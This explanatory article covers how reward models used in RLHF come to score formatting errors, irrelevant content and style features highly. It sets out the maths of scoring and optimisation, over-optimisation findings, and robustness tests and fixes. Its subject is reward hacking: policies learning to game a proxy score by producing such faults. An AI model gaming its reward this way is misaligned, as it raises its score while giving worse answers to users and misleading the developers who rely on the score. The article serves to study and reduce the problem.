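# Reward models that reward formatting errors and irrelevant content

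## How reward models score responses, and what counts as a fault

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers of AI assistants use these scores in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every response a language model produces during training. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

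A reward model's score only approximates what people want. Some reward models give high scores to responses with broken structure, stray spacing or appended code unrelated to the question, and a policy trained against them can start producing these faults. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a policy raising its score without improving its responses, or even while making them worse.

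### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, x. An annotator, which may be a person or another language model, has marked one response as better (y+) and the other as worse (y−). Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small output layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, r(x, y). That number scores the whole response and doesn't show how much each part contributed.

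The link between the scores and the pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the score, the formula becomes:

P(y+ preferred to y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 point gives 73%, and a gap of 3 points gives 95%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the better response leads by 1 point and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, most easily by correcting the pairs that the model ranks badly wrong.

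Lambert points out that only differences in scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 7 therefore means little by itself, and a fair test of a reward model compares two responses to the same prompt. The loss also doesn't record why the annotator chose y+, so it treats a response chosen for its accuracy the same as one chosen for its tone or tidy layout. Saying that a reward model "prefers" something means only that the model gives it the higher score.

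### Scalar models, judges and verifiers

A reward model that outputs a single number is called a scalar reward model. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) distinguishes scalar models from generative reward models, which write a critique or verdict in words. Generative reward models are LLM judges, meaning language models that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade responses. A program then converts the verdict into a reward. Judges also have known biases, which people often try to correct with instructions. For example, Lambert reprints a widely used judge prompt that includes an instruction to ignore the length and order of the responses. A scalar model has no such instructions to edit, so changing what it rewards generally means retraining it or altering its internals or output.

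Rule-based verifiers are ordinary programs that compare a final answer with a known solution or run code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used two such rules with equal weight to train a reasoning model, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning inside designated tags. A verifier catches every missing tag if someone wrote a check for it, but it misses faults nobody anticipated and cannot grade a short story or a reply to an anxious patient. Baldo and colleagues make a similar point about LLM judges that grade against a written list of criteria, since these judges reward only what the list's writers thought to include.

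In practice, developers combine these tools. For general requests, DeepSeek-AI trained a scalar model of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs labeled by an LLM judge. The judge, an earlier DeepSeek model, compared each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear margin. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. The judge's other biases could still pass into the scalar model through its labels. For mathematics, code and logic, the company avoided learned reward models because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

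### How a score changes what the policy writes

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the language model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If 15 of 16 responses are equally good and score the same, but the last has a broken table and scores 1 point higher, the system returns the one with the broken table. It would do the same if the gap were a hundredth of a point, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. In rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune the language model on the winning responses, which trains it to imitate the one with the broken table.

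Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap as well. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, often 16, and each response receives a reward. The method then computes an advantage for each one, which in its simplest form is the reward minus the mean reward of the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

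An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. In the group with the broken table, the 15 equal responses each score s and the malformed one scores s + 1. The group mean is s + 1/16, so the malformed response gets an advantage of 15/16 and each of the sound responses gets −1/16. The update therefore makes the malformed response more likely and the others slightly less likely. Scores in real groups are never this even, but in a group of 16, a fault that adds 1 point to a response's score always adds 15/16 to its advantage, whatever the other responses scored.

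The original version of GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the malformed response in the example an advantage of about 3.9. It would have the same advantage if it led by 0.01 points instead of 1, because the division removes the scale of the rewards. Lambert notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score nearly alike, and those are the prompts where a trivial preference can decide the order. DeepSeek-AI kept the division, while Baldo and colleagues left it out.

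GRPO with a single score per response assigns the same advantage to every token, so a correct explanation and the stray tag after it are reinforced equally. If the tag doesn't itself raise the score, this effect should average out over many prompts. If it does, the model can become increasingly likely to produce the tag over thousands of updates.

Developers usually restrain the policy with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single response, the penalised reward is roughly:

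r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a malformed response has become 10,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the logarithm of that ratio is about 9.2. The penalty is then 0.92 points when β is 0.1, which almost cancels a preference worth 1 point, but less than 0.01 points when β is 0.001. DeepSeek-AI used a coefficient of 0.001, although the comparison is not exact because GRPO puts the penalty into the loss instead of the reward.

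The penalty measures departure from the reference policy, regardless of quality. It is large for faults the reference policy rarely produced and small for common ones, and it applies equally to useful changes. It also depends on which reference the developers choose. DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer discouraged any habit the policy had already acquired.

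### Errors, irrelevant content, style and length

A formatting error is a fault in a response's structure that no reader would want, such as an unclosed code block, a broken tag or triple spaces between words. Irrelevant content is text or code that does nothing to answer the prompt. A style preference favors legitimate formatting that some readers sometimes want, such as bold text, headings or lists, though the preference can be excessive.

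Researchers can measure all of these with matched pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature being tested. *SteerRM* (2026), which studies how to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown (the plain-text notation for headings, bold and lists), scores the same content with and without the notation and takes the difference. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) averages such differences over many prompts and calls the result the feature's bias strength. A positive bias strength means only that the reward model gives higher scores, on average, to responses with the feature. The paper calls this a bias only if an LLM judge chooses the version with the feature less than half the time.

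The second condition separates faults from matters of taste, but it is only as reliable as the judge applying it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that researchers have catalogued systematic biases in LLM judges too, including a preference for long answers. This matters little for most formatting errors, because even a crude judge can recognize a problem like triple spacing. It matters more for irrelevant content, where a judge may mistake a confident digression for thoroughness.

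Length bias, a tendency to score longer responses higher whatever their quality, is the oldest complaint about reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found it among five strong reward models. It is easily confused with the faults above because many of them add length. If a response scores higher with a script appended, the cause might be the code or just the extra text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, so even triple spacing makes a response longer without adding a word. Length bias and these faults still need separate treatment, because a blanket penalty on length can strip out useful content, as *Reward Bias Substitution* warns, while removing surplus spaces from ordinary prose takes nothing away from the reader.

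### Hard cases

If a user asks for the capital of Australia and gets "Canberra" followed by a working program that sorts a list, the program is irrelevant content, even though the answer is correct. There is no formatting error, because the code runs. If a user asks how compound interest works, a short function that computes it is relevant even though the user did not request it, and at worst it makes the reply too long. A workable test for irrelevance is whether deleting the passage would lose anything that helps with the prompt.

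An unclosed code fence is a clearer case. In Markdown, a line of three backticks opens a block of code and another closes it. Without the second, the rest of the reply appears as code. This is a formatting error even when the code is correct. It is still an error when the block comes last and the display software closes it automatically, because a program that looks for the closing line to extract the code may still fail. A response cut off at its maximum length often has the same fault because it ends inside an open block. The length limit causes the error in that case, so anyone counting these errors should count truncated responses separately.

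Valid HTML can be faulty too. If a one-sentence answer is wrapped in six nested containers that have no effect on the page, a browser will accept it and a syntax checker will pass it. Syntax checkers reliably find broken structure but hardly ever find redundant structure. Judged by what any reader would want, the extra tags are a mild formatting error, but they are not a fault if the user's page template needs them.

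Using a list where prose would have read better is a matter of style. The right form depends on the request, and reward models' scores also vary with the request. Wang and colleagues measured one leading scalar model's bias toward lists and found a strength of 0.02 over a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. On requests for how-to guides it was 2.30, which corresponds to a predicted 91% preference for lists. Many readers would also prefer lists in how-to guides.

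If the user explicitly asked for prose, a response written as a list fails to follow instructions. So does a paragraph of good English given to a program that expects JSON, a notation for structured data. This can do more damage than a stray tag, since the program may stop working, but it isn't a formatting error, because the paragraph is well formed and would be a fine answer to another prompt. JSON with a missing bracket is a formatting error under any prompt.

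All of these verdicts concern single responses, but some habits become a problem only when many responses share them. Baldo and colleagues give the example of opening a reply with "Okay", which is harmless once but tiresome when most replies do it. A matched pair can't settle whether such an opening is a fault, because the objection is to how often it occurs.

### Three separate questions

Different claims about these faults are easily confused, but they need different evidence. Matched pairs of responses can show whether a reward model prefers a fault, without any training. Wang and colleagues used this method to find that one reward model often favours triple-spaced text.

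A policy does not necessarily learn a fault that its reward model rewards. Training can reinforce only responses that the policy actually writes, and Wang and colleagues caution that some of the text their reward model scores highly may be so unlike anything the reference policy would produce that the policy never writes it during training. Showing that a policy has learned the fault requires counting how often the fault appears in its responses before and after training.

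The remaining question is whether the fault appears in an assistant that people use and, if so, where it came from. A stray tag in a reply might come from the reward model, but it might equally come from examples the assistant imitated earlier in training, or from the software that assembles and displays the reply.

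## Why a reward model can score a malformed response highly

A reward model can learn to score a fault such as an unclosed code block highly, even though developers don't intend this and annotators rarely choose a response for having one. This can happen in at least four ways. The training pairs may not determine how the fault is scored, the fault may share features with good answers, a bonus for another quality may outweigh the penalty for the fault, or the reward model may receive different text from what people read. The support for these explanations ranges from a short proof to informed guesswork, and more than one can apply to the same fault.

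### Faults missing from the training pairs

Suppose that no response in a preference dataset has triple spaces between its words. Take any reward model r and build a second one that adds c points whenever they appear:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c · t(y), where t(y) = 1 if y has triple spaces and 0 otherwise

On every training pair, t(y) is 0 for both responses, so the two models predict the same preferences and have the same loss, whether c is −10 or +10. The same is true if both responses in a pair contain the fault, because c cancels. Adding more pairs of either kind doesn't change this. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the dataset.

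The proof doesn't show that faults get high scores, and the trained network may well give a triple-spaced response a low one. The score depends on how the network generalises from its training pairs and from its earlier training as a language model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified case with no generalisation, in which every response has its own independent reward. Comparisons then give no information about a response that nobody compared, so the best estimate of its reward is the overall average. A real reward model does generalise from one response to another, but less reliably when the text is unlike anything in its training pairs.

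Some experimental evidence suggests that a reward model can have preferences its training pairs did not teach. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deleted the samples containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on 200 matched pairs for each feature. It chose the list version 51% of the time and the bold version 57.5% of the time. With 200 pairs, chance alone gives a standard deviation of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the result for bold is suggestive at best. If the preference is real, it plausibly came from the chat model the researchers used to build the reward model, since that chat model already wrote a lot of bold text.

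### Features that accompany preferred answers

A reward model can lower its loss by using a feature of the responses that predicts the annotators' choices, whether or not that feature caused them. Suppose annotators choose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other response has none. A reward model that used only this feature would minimise its loss by scoring responses with lists ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher. Real reward models use many features, so the actual weight will differ, but lists will still raise the score somewhat unless other features fully account for the annotators' preference for them.

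The 65.5% figure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which counted it in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use for training. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.18. The researchers then tested four reward models trained on Skywork, along with three LLM judges. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 queries to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair.

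The models chose the list version in 89.5% of matched pairs, where the list is almost the only difference, so even a small weight on lists can decide nearly every comparison. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 65.5% for ordinary pairs, where the content differs too. People also tended to prefer the lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the matched pairs. Jargon is more worrying because the data tilted only slightly toward it, yet the reward models strongly preferred it and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

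These are correlations, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, which is good evidence that the pairs control these preferences. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had matched people's preference for lists before the fine-tuning.

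Zhang and colleagues ran the more direct experiment. They took the dataset without bold text or lists and added a few matched pairs, in which the preferred response had one of these features and the rejected response was the same text without it. In the table below, both figures in the first row come from a single reward model trained without the added pairs, and every other figure comes from a separately trained reward model.

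| Matched pairs added | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. So few were enough partly because the two responses in each added pair differ only in the feature, so training can lower the loss on that pair only by making the model score the feature higher. The researchers had also removed every pair that might have counteracted this. In an ordinary dataset, 500 pairs would probably have less effect.

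Reward models' preferences follow their training data less closely outside such experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that the biases of several public models match the statistics of their training data, but their figures include an exception. In one dataset, exclamation marks were slightly rarer in preferred responses (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24%), yet a model trained on it favoured responses with exclamation marks in 72% of matched pairs.

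In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for such correlations in RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. A language model proposed surface patterns and wrote each one as a small program that returns true or false. The researchers kept a pattern only if it correlated with chosen or rejected answers in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The next section describes an answer-format artefact in RewardBench 2's predecessor.

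Whether a pattern was associated with chosen or rejected answers varied with the task. In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being rejected, as did answers with more than three bullet points. In the Factuality subset, Markdown headings were associated with chosen answers. None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the subset on following precise instructions.

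In the Math subset, mismatched parentheses, which look like a formatting error, multiplied the odds that an answer was the chosen one by 3.34. Together with the other published figures, this implies that about 48% of answers with mismatched parentheses were chosen, against 22% of the rest. The mismatches need not be mistakes, since a half-open interval such as [0, 1) has unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and so does a list numbered 1), 2), 3). Square brackets were also associated with chosen answers, which fits the interval explanation.

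Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on these patterns, and a model may not rely on a pattern just because it is in the training data. In their work on text classifiers, one pattern multiplied the odds of a label by 10 in the training data, but neither of the two classifiers they trained on that data relied on it.

Most of this evidence concerns style. Extending it to errors relies on the conjecture that good technical answers contain more code blocks, tables and tags, each of which can break. A reward model that raises the score for the line that opens a code block may raise it just as much when the closing line is missing.

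### One number for many qualities

A response with a fault can outscore one without it even if the reward model penalizes the fault. If apparent thoroughness adds 1.5 points and a broken table subtracts 0.5, a thorough-looking answer with a broken table scores 1 point higher than a plain, well-formed one. This holds for any scorer that adds up feature scores, but how often it explains real high scores is an open question. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) build a general theory on this idea, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They propose that compressing many human criteria into one score gives too much influence to surface features such as length and formatting, and that policies then produce more of these features because they are easier to generate than better reasoning.

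Scoring a matched pair of responses that differ only in whether the table is broken can distinguish this case from the previous ones, because here repairing the table would raise the score. The policy would therefore score higher by writing thorough answers with well-formed tables. The broken tables should persist through long training only if the policy has difficulty writing thorough answers without them.

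Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, sometimes rated weaker content with bold text above better content without it. They give examples but don't report how often this happened. Scoring several qualities separately and then combining the scores helped only partly. One public reward model built this way was close to neutral on lists and emojis but scored the bold version higher in 98% of matched pairs.

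*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which penalizing length shifted training pressure from length to confidence. Researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in a response. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Someone checking only length would have judged the penalty a success. The paper also proves a broader limit on audits that use fixed data, which the section on auditing covers.

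### When the reward model and the reader see different text

A malformed response may score highly because the text the reward model scores differs from the text a person reads. One program prepares the reward model's input and another displays the response, and either can alter the text. Engineers can check for this in a particular system by comparing the two versions, but it is conjecture as a general explanation of high scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists restricted context windows among the causes of lossy scores but does not measure their effect.

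Truncation is the simplest case. Reward models have a maximum input length, which Zhang and colleagues set at 3,096 tokens when training theirs. If the software cuts off the end of a longer response, the reward model cannot penalise a table that breaks in the missing part. The cut also changes the last token, from which a scalar model usually computes its score. The section on training runs describes a case of truncated input.

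The chat template, the fixed markup that separates the turns of a conversation, can also hide faults. If the software trims stray markers before scoring, responses that differ only by a stray marker become the same string and get the same score.

Display software can hide a formatting fault from annotators. Web pages normally collapse a run of spaces into one, so annotators who read responses there may never see or penalize triple spacing, although the reward model receives every space. If the language model that wrote the better answers also happened to add extra spaces, the reward model could learn to score extra spaces higher. An unclosed code block, by contrast, is conspicuous on the screen but is only one missing line in the raw text.

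### How optimisation multiplies a small preference

A preference of a point or less may look harmless, but the effect of optimisation on it is exponential. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For each prompt, the best possible policy is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one substitution. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π:

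expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term with Z(x) doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is optimal.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z(x), so the odds of the first against the second change by a factor of exp(gap / β), where the gap is the first response's score minus the second's. The odds that a response has a given fault change by the same factor if responses with the fault are otherwise like the rest. The table uses invented gaps and a β of 0.1.

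| Gap in score | Factor on the odds | A fault in 1 of 1,000 responses rises to | A fault in 1 of 1,000,000 rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 1.0 | about 22,000 | 96% | 2% |
| 1.5 | about 3.3 million | 99.97% | 77% |

At a gap of 1 point, the policy that produces the fault 96% of the time gains about 0.96 points of reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.64, so the reward outweighs the penalty. The fault reaches half of all responses when the gap equals β times the logarithm of the initial odds against it. With β at 0.1, that gap is 0.69 points for a fault found in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses, and only twice that, 1.38 points, for a fault found in 1 in a million.

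*Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant has the same effect as dividing β, the weight on the KL penalty, by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to very different policies at the same β.

### Why training runs fall short of the optimum

Zhang and colleagues started with a penalty weight of 0.01 for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds of a fault worth 1 point by e^100, a number with 44 digits. No training run comes close to that increase, because runs have a limited number of updates, PPO and GRPO limit how far each update can move the policy, and developers usually stop early. A neural network also can't set the probability of each response independently, since a change that makes one response more likely affects many others.

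Sampling imposes a stricter limit, because training can reinforce only what the policy writes. If a fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 responses, a batch of 512 contains it with probability 1 − 0.999^512, or about 40%. The fault will turn up within a few updates, and each appearance can make the next one more likely. If it occurs in 1 of 1 million responses, the chance is about 0.05% per batch. DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards for 400 steps. In 400 batches of 512 responses, such a fault would have about a 19% chance of appearing at all, so most runs of that length would not reach the formula's 2%.

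These chances are based on the fault's starting rate, which may change before the fault first appears. If training reinforces long answers with many code blocks, unclosed blocks may also become more common, and the policy may then write them often enough for the reward model's preference to reinforce them.

This barrier doesn't apply to common features. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train chat models that already wrote some bold text and lists, and both became more frequent, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither feature. In their tests of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage, the amount of formatting depended on when the responses were labelled. One round of labelling on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as a single pass over 60,000. Further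 rounds, in which the reward model scored fresh responses from the updated policy, raised formatting well beyond that level. PPO, which also scores fresh responses throughout, produced more formatting than the single pass too.

### Over-optimisation

Preferences for particular faults are part of a broader problem described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' scores from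 the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at d = a / b. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance.

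Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores become unreliable. This is the gap-in-the-data mechanism described above, though here it is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not isolate it. They also considered the case where the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise. Under their assumptions, such noise can slow the gains but can't reverse them. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, for example, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of real improvement.

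In these runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty did not produce better responses at the same distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

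*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small, exactly solvable model in which the outcome depends on how common the overrated outputs are. When the proxy overrated rare, bad outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimisation grew stronger. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start. Real improvement can therefore hide a rare fault for a while, so a rising quality score early in training is weak evidence that the reward model is sound.

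Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%. If K grows faster than log M, the extra optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing responses, so they did not test the law in an actual training run.

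None of these curves measures formatting errors, and the experiments with language models used another model to judge quality. If that gold model, like the proxy, gives higher scores to responses with a stray tag, a policy that learns to produce the tag appears to improve.

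## Tests with faults written by hand

The most direct way to learn how a reward model treats a fault is to add the fault to a response and look at the score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did this in *reWordBench* by applying 28 transformations to the chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. These transformations should not change which response is better. Some add fixed text or symbols, others imitate natural noise such as typing errors, and the rest apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts.

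The researchers tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model favours the chosen response, before and after each transformation. They used rankings because a change in the raw score can be legitimate. For example, quotation marks around a whole response are bad style, so a good reward model might well give that response a lower score. If both responses have the marks, their scores should fall by about the same amount and their order should stay the same.

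### Spaces, quotation marks and leftover code

The table shows ranking accuracy before and after six of the transformations. The first two models are scalar and come from the developer Skywork. The third is a generative model from Meta.

| Transformation | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | Self-taught Evaluator 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around every punctuation mark | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% | 89% → 88% |
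| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 92% → 92% |
| Meaningless string at the end | 92% → 85% | 85% → 79% | 89% → 89% |
| Minified code | 93% → 91% | 80% → 62% | 98% → 96% |
| The other response's code appended | 93% → 15% | 80% → 49% | 98% → 81% |
| Answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 84% → 79% |

Odd spacing and extra quotation marks each lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 points in any of the ten models, even though the researchers altered the prompt as well as the responses. The meaningless string, "and true is true" or "and false is not true" repeated five times, lowered accuracy by up to 7 points in the scalar models and by no more than 1 in the generative ones. One scalar model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, instead rose from 71% to 83%. Most small changes raised that model's accuracy, which suggests that its ranking of the original responses was fragile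 too.

Minification shortens a program's variable names and removes unneeded whitespace without changing what the program does. Four of the ten models lost 7 points or more, even though minification had made both programs in each pair equally hard to read.

Appending leftover code lowered accuracy far more. Wu and colleagues added the rejected program to the end of the chosen one, and the chosen program to the end of the rejected one. Every Python answer in RewardBench ends in a return statement, so the added lines never run, and the chosen response still works while the rejected one still fails. All seven scalar models fell to 50% or below, where chance is about 50%. Skywork 8B scored 15%, so it usually favoured the response that fails, which ends with the working program. That may be because a scalar model usually computes its score from the last token, but the experiment doesn't test this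 explanation.

Misleading comments in the code had a similar effect. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% when "# bad" followed each line of the chosen program and "# good" followed each line of the rejected one. Nine of the ten lost 7 points or less when "# bad" was used in both programs. The damage therefore came mainly from the wording of the comments rather than the clutter they added.

Some of the worst results came from replacing letters with others that look the same to a reader. Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, gives different codes to some letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "e". Swapping in such lookalikes cut Skywork 8B's accuracy from 90% to 59%. This is the reverse of the case in which a web page hides triple spaces from annotators, because here the hidden difference changes the scores.

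The last row of the table shows a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box (LaTeX is a notation for typesetting formulas), while the rejected response puts it under a Markdown heading. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly based on the box alone. When the researchers swapped the two formats, Skywork 8B's accuracy fell from just above 95% to 73%. It still ranked most pairs correctly, so it was not relying only on the box. One of the ten models, InternLM2-20B, had no drop in accuracy.

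### Why a ranking failure is not a preference

These results are easy to misread as a list of faults that reward models like. Suppose that the chosen response leads the rejected one by g points, and that a fault changes their scores by d₁ and d₂ respectively. The new lead is:

g′ = g + d₁ − d₂

The ranking fails if g′ is negative. Bias strength measures whether the model prefers the fault, meaning that d₁ and d₂ are positive on average. If quotation marks added 3 points to every response, the lead and the ranking accuracy would stay the same, even though the model favours quotation marks. If a fault took 2 points from the chosen response and nothing from the rejected one, a lead of 1 point would become a deficit, even though the model penalises the fault.

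The small accuracy losses for spacing and quotation marks therefore don't rule out a preference for either. Wu and colleagues also found that some transformations changed raw scores drastically while barely affecting accuracy. The collapse on leftover code doesn't show that reward models favour it, either. To test that, someone would have to score a matched pair, the chosen program with and without the extra lines.

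Swapping the answer formats of chosen and rejected responses comes closer to testing preference. Removing the box around the final answer lowered the scores of chosen responses, and adding it raised the scores of rejected ones, although the reasoning and final answer stayed the same. The models seem to favour the box, but this is a style preference because a box is a legitimate format.

### Training for equal scores

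Wu and colleagues' repair was to train a reward model to give paraphrases the same score. They had Llama-3-70B rewrite each response y in the training data as a paraphrase ỹ. Their data came with scores s instead of preference pairs, so the loss for one example was:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term trains the score to match the label, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of the original and its paraphrase. The second term has a weight, α, of 10, so consistency counts heavily.

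On ordinary conversation prompts, the accuracy of a model trained without the second term fell from 93.6% to 78.3% under the transformations, while the regularised model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 82.6%. The benefit was not limited to paraphrases. Averaged over all the other transformations, the loss on these prompts shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. However, regularisation lowered accuracy on the unmodified benchmark by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the category. The drop was largest on safety prompts, where the regularised model was also 2.2 points less accurate on the transformed text.

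The researchers also used both reward models for best-of-n sampling with 64 responses per prompt and fine-tuned a language model on the winning responses. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be stronger evidence.

Wording can also affect reward in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports an experiment with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution instead of only its result. A policy trained against the model gained reward, but rewording its responses removed 43% of the gain.

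A reward model should give paraphrases equal scores, but it should penalize formatting errors. For example, a response with an unclosed code block should score lower than the same response with the block closed. Training the reward model to score both equally would remove any preference for the error, but the policy would then get no extra reward for closing its code blocks.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties with examples that do have a better and a worse side. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one of these qualities at a time, and the reward model learns to rank the better version higher. For the ties, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither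 is now of any use, so the reward model should score them equally, however long or neatly formatted they are. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is:

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest when Δ is zero. The ties discourage the reward model from rewarding surface features for their own sake, without anyone having to list those features in advance. They don't include pairs that compare a good answer with the same answer plus something irrelevant, which should not tie.

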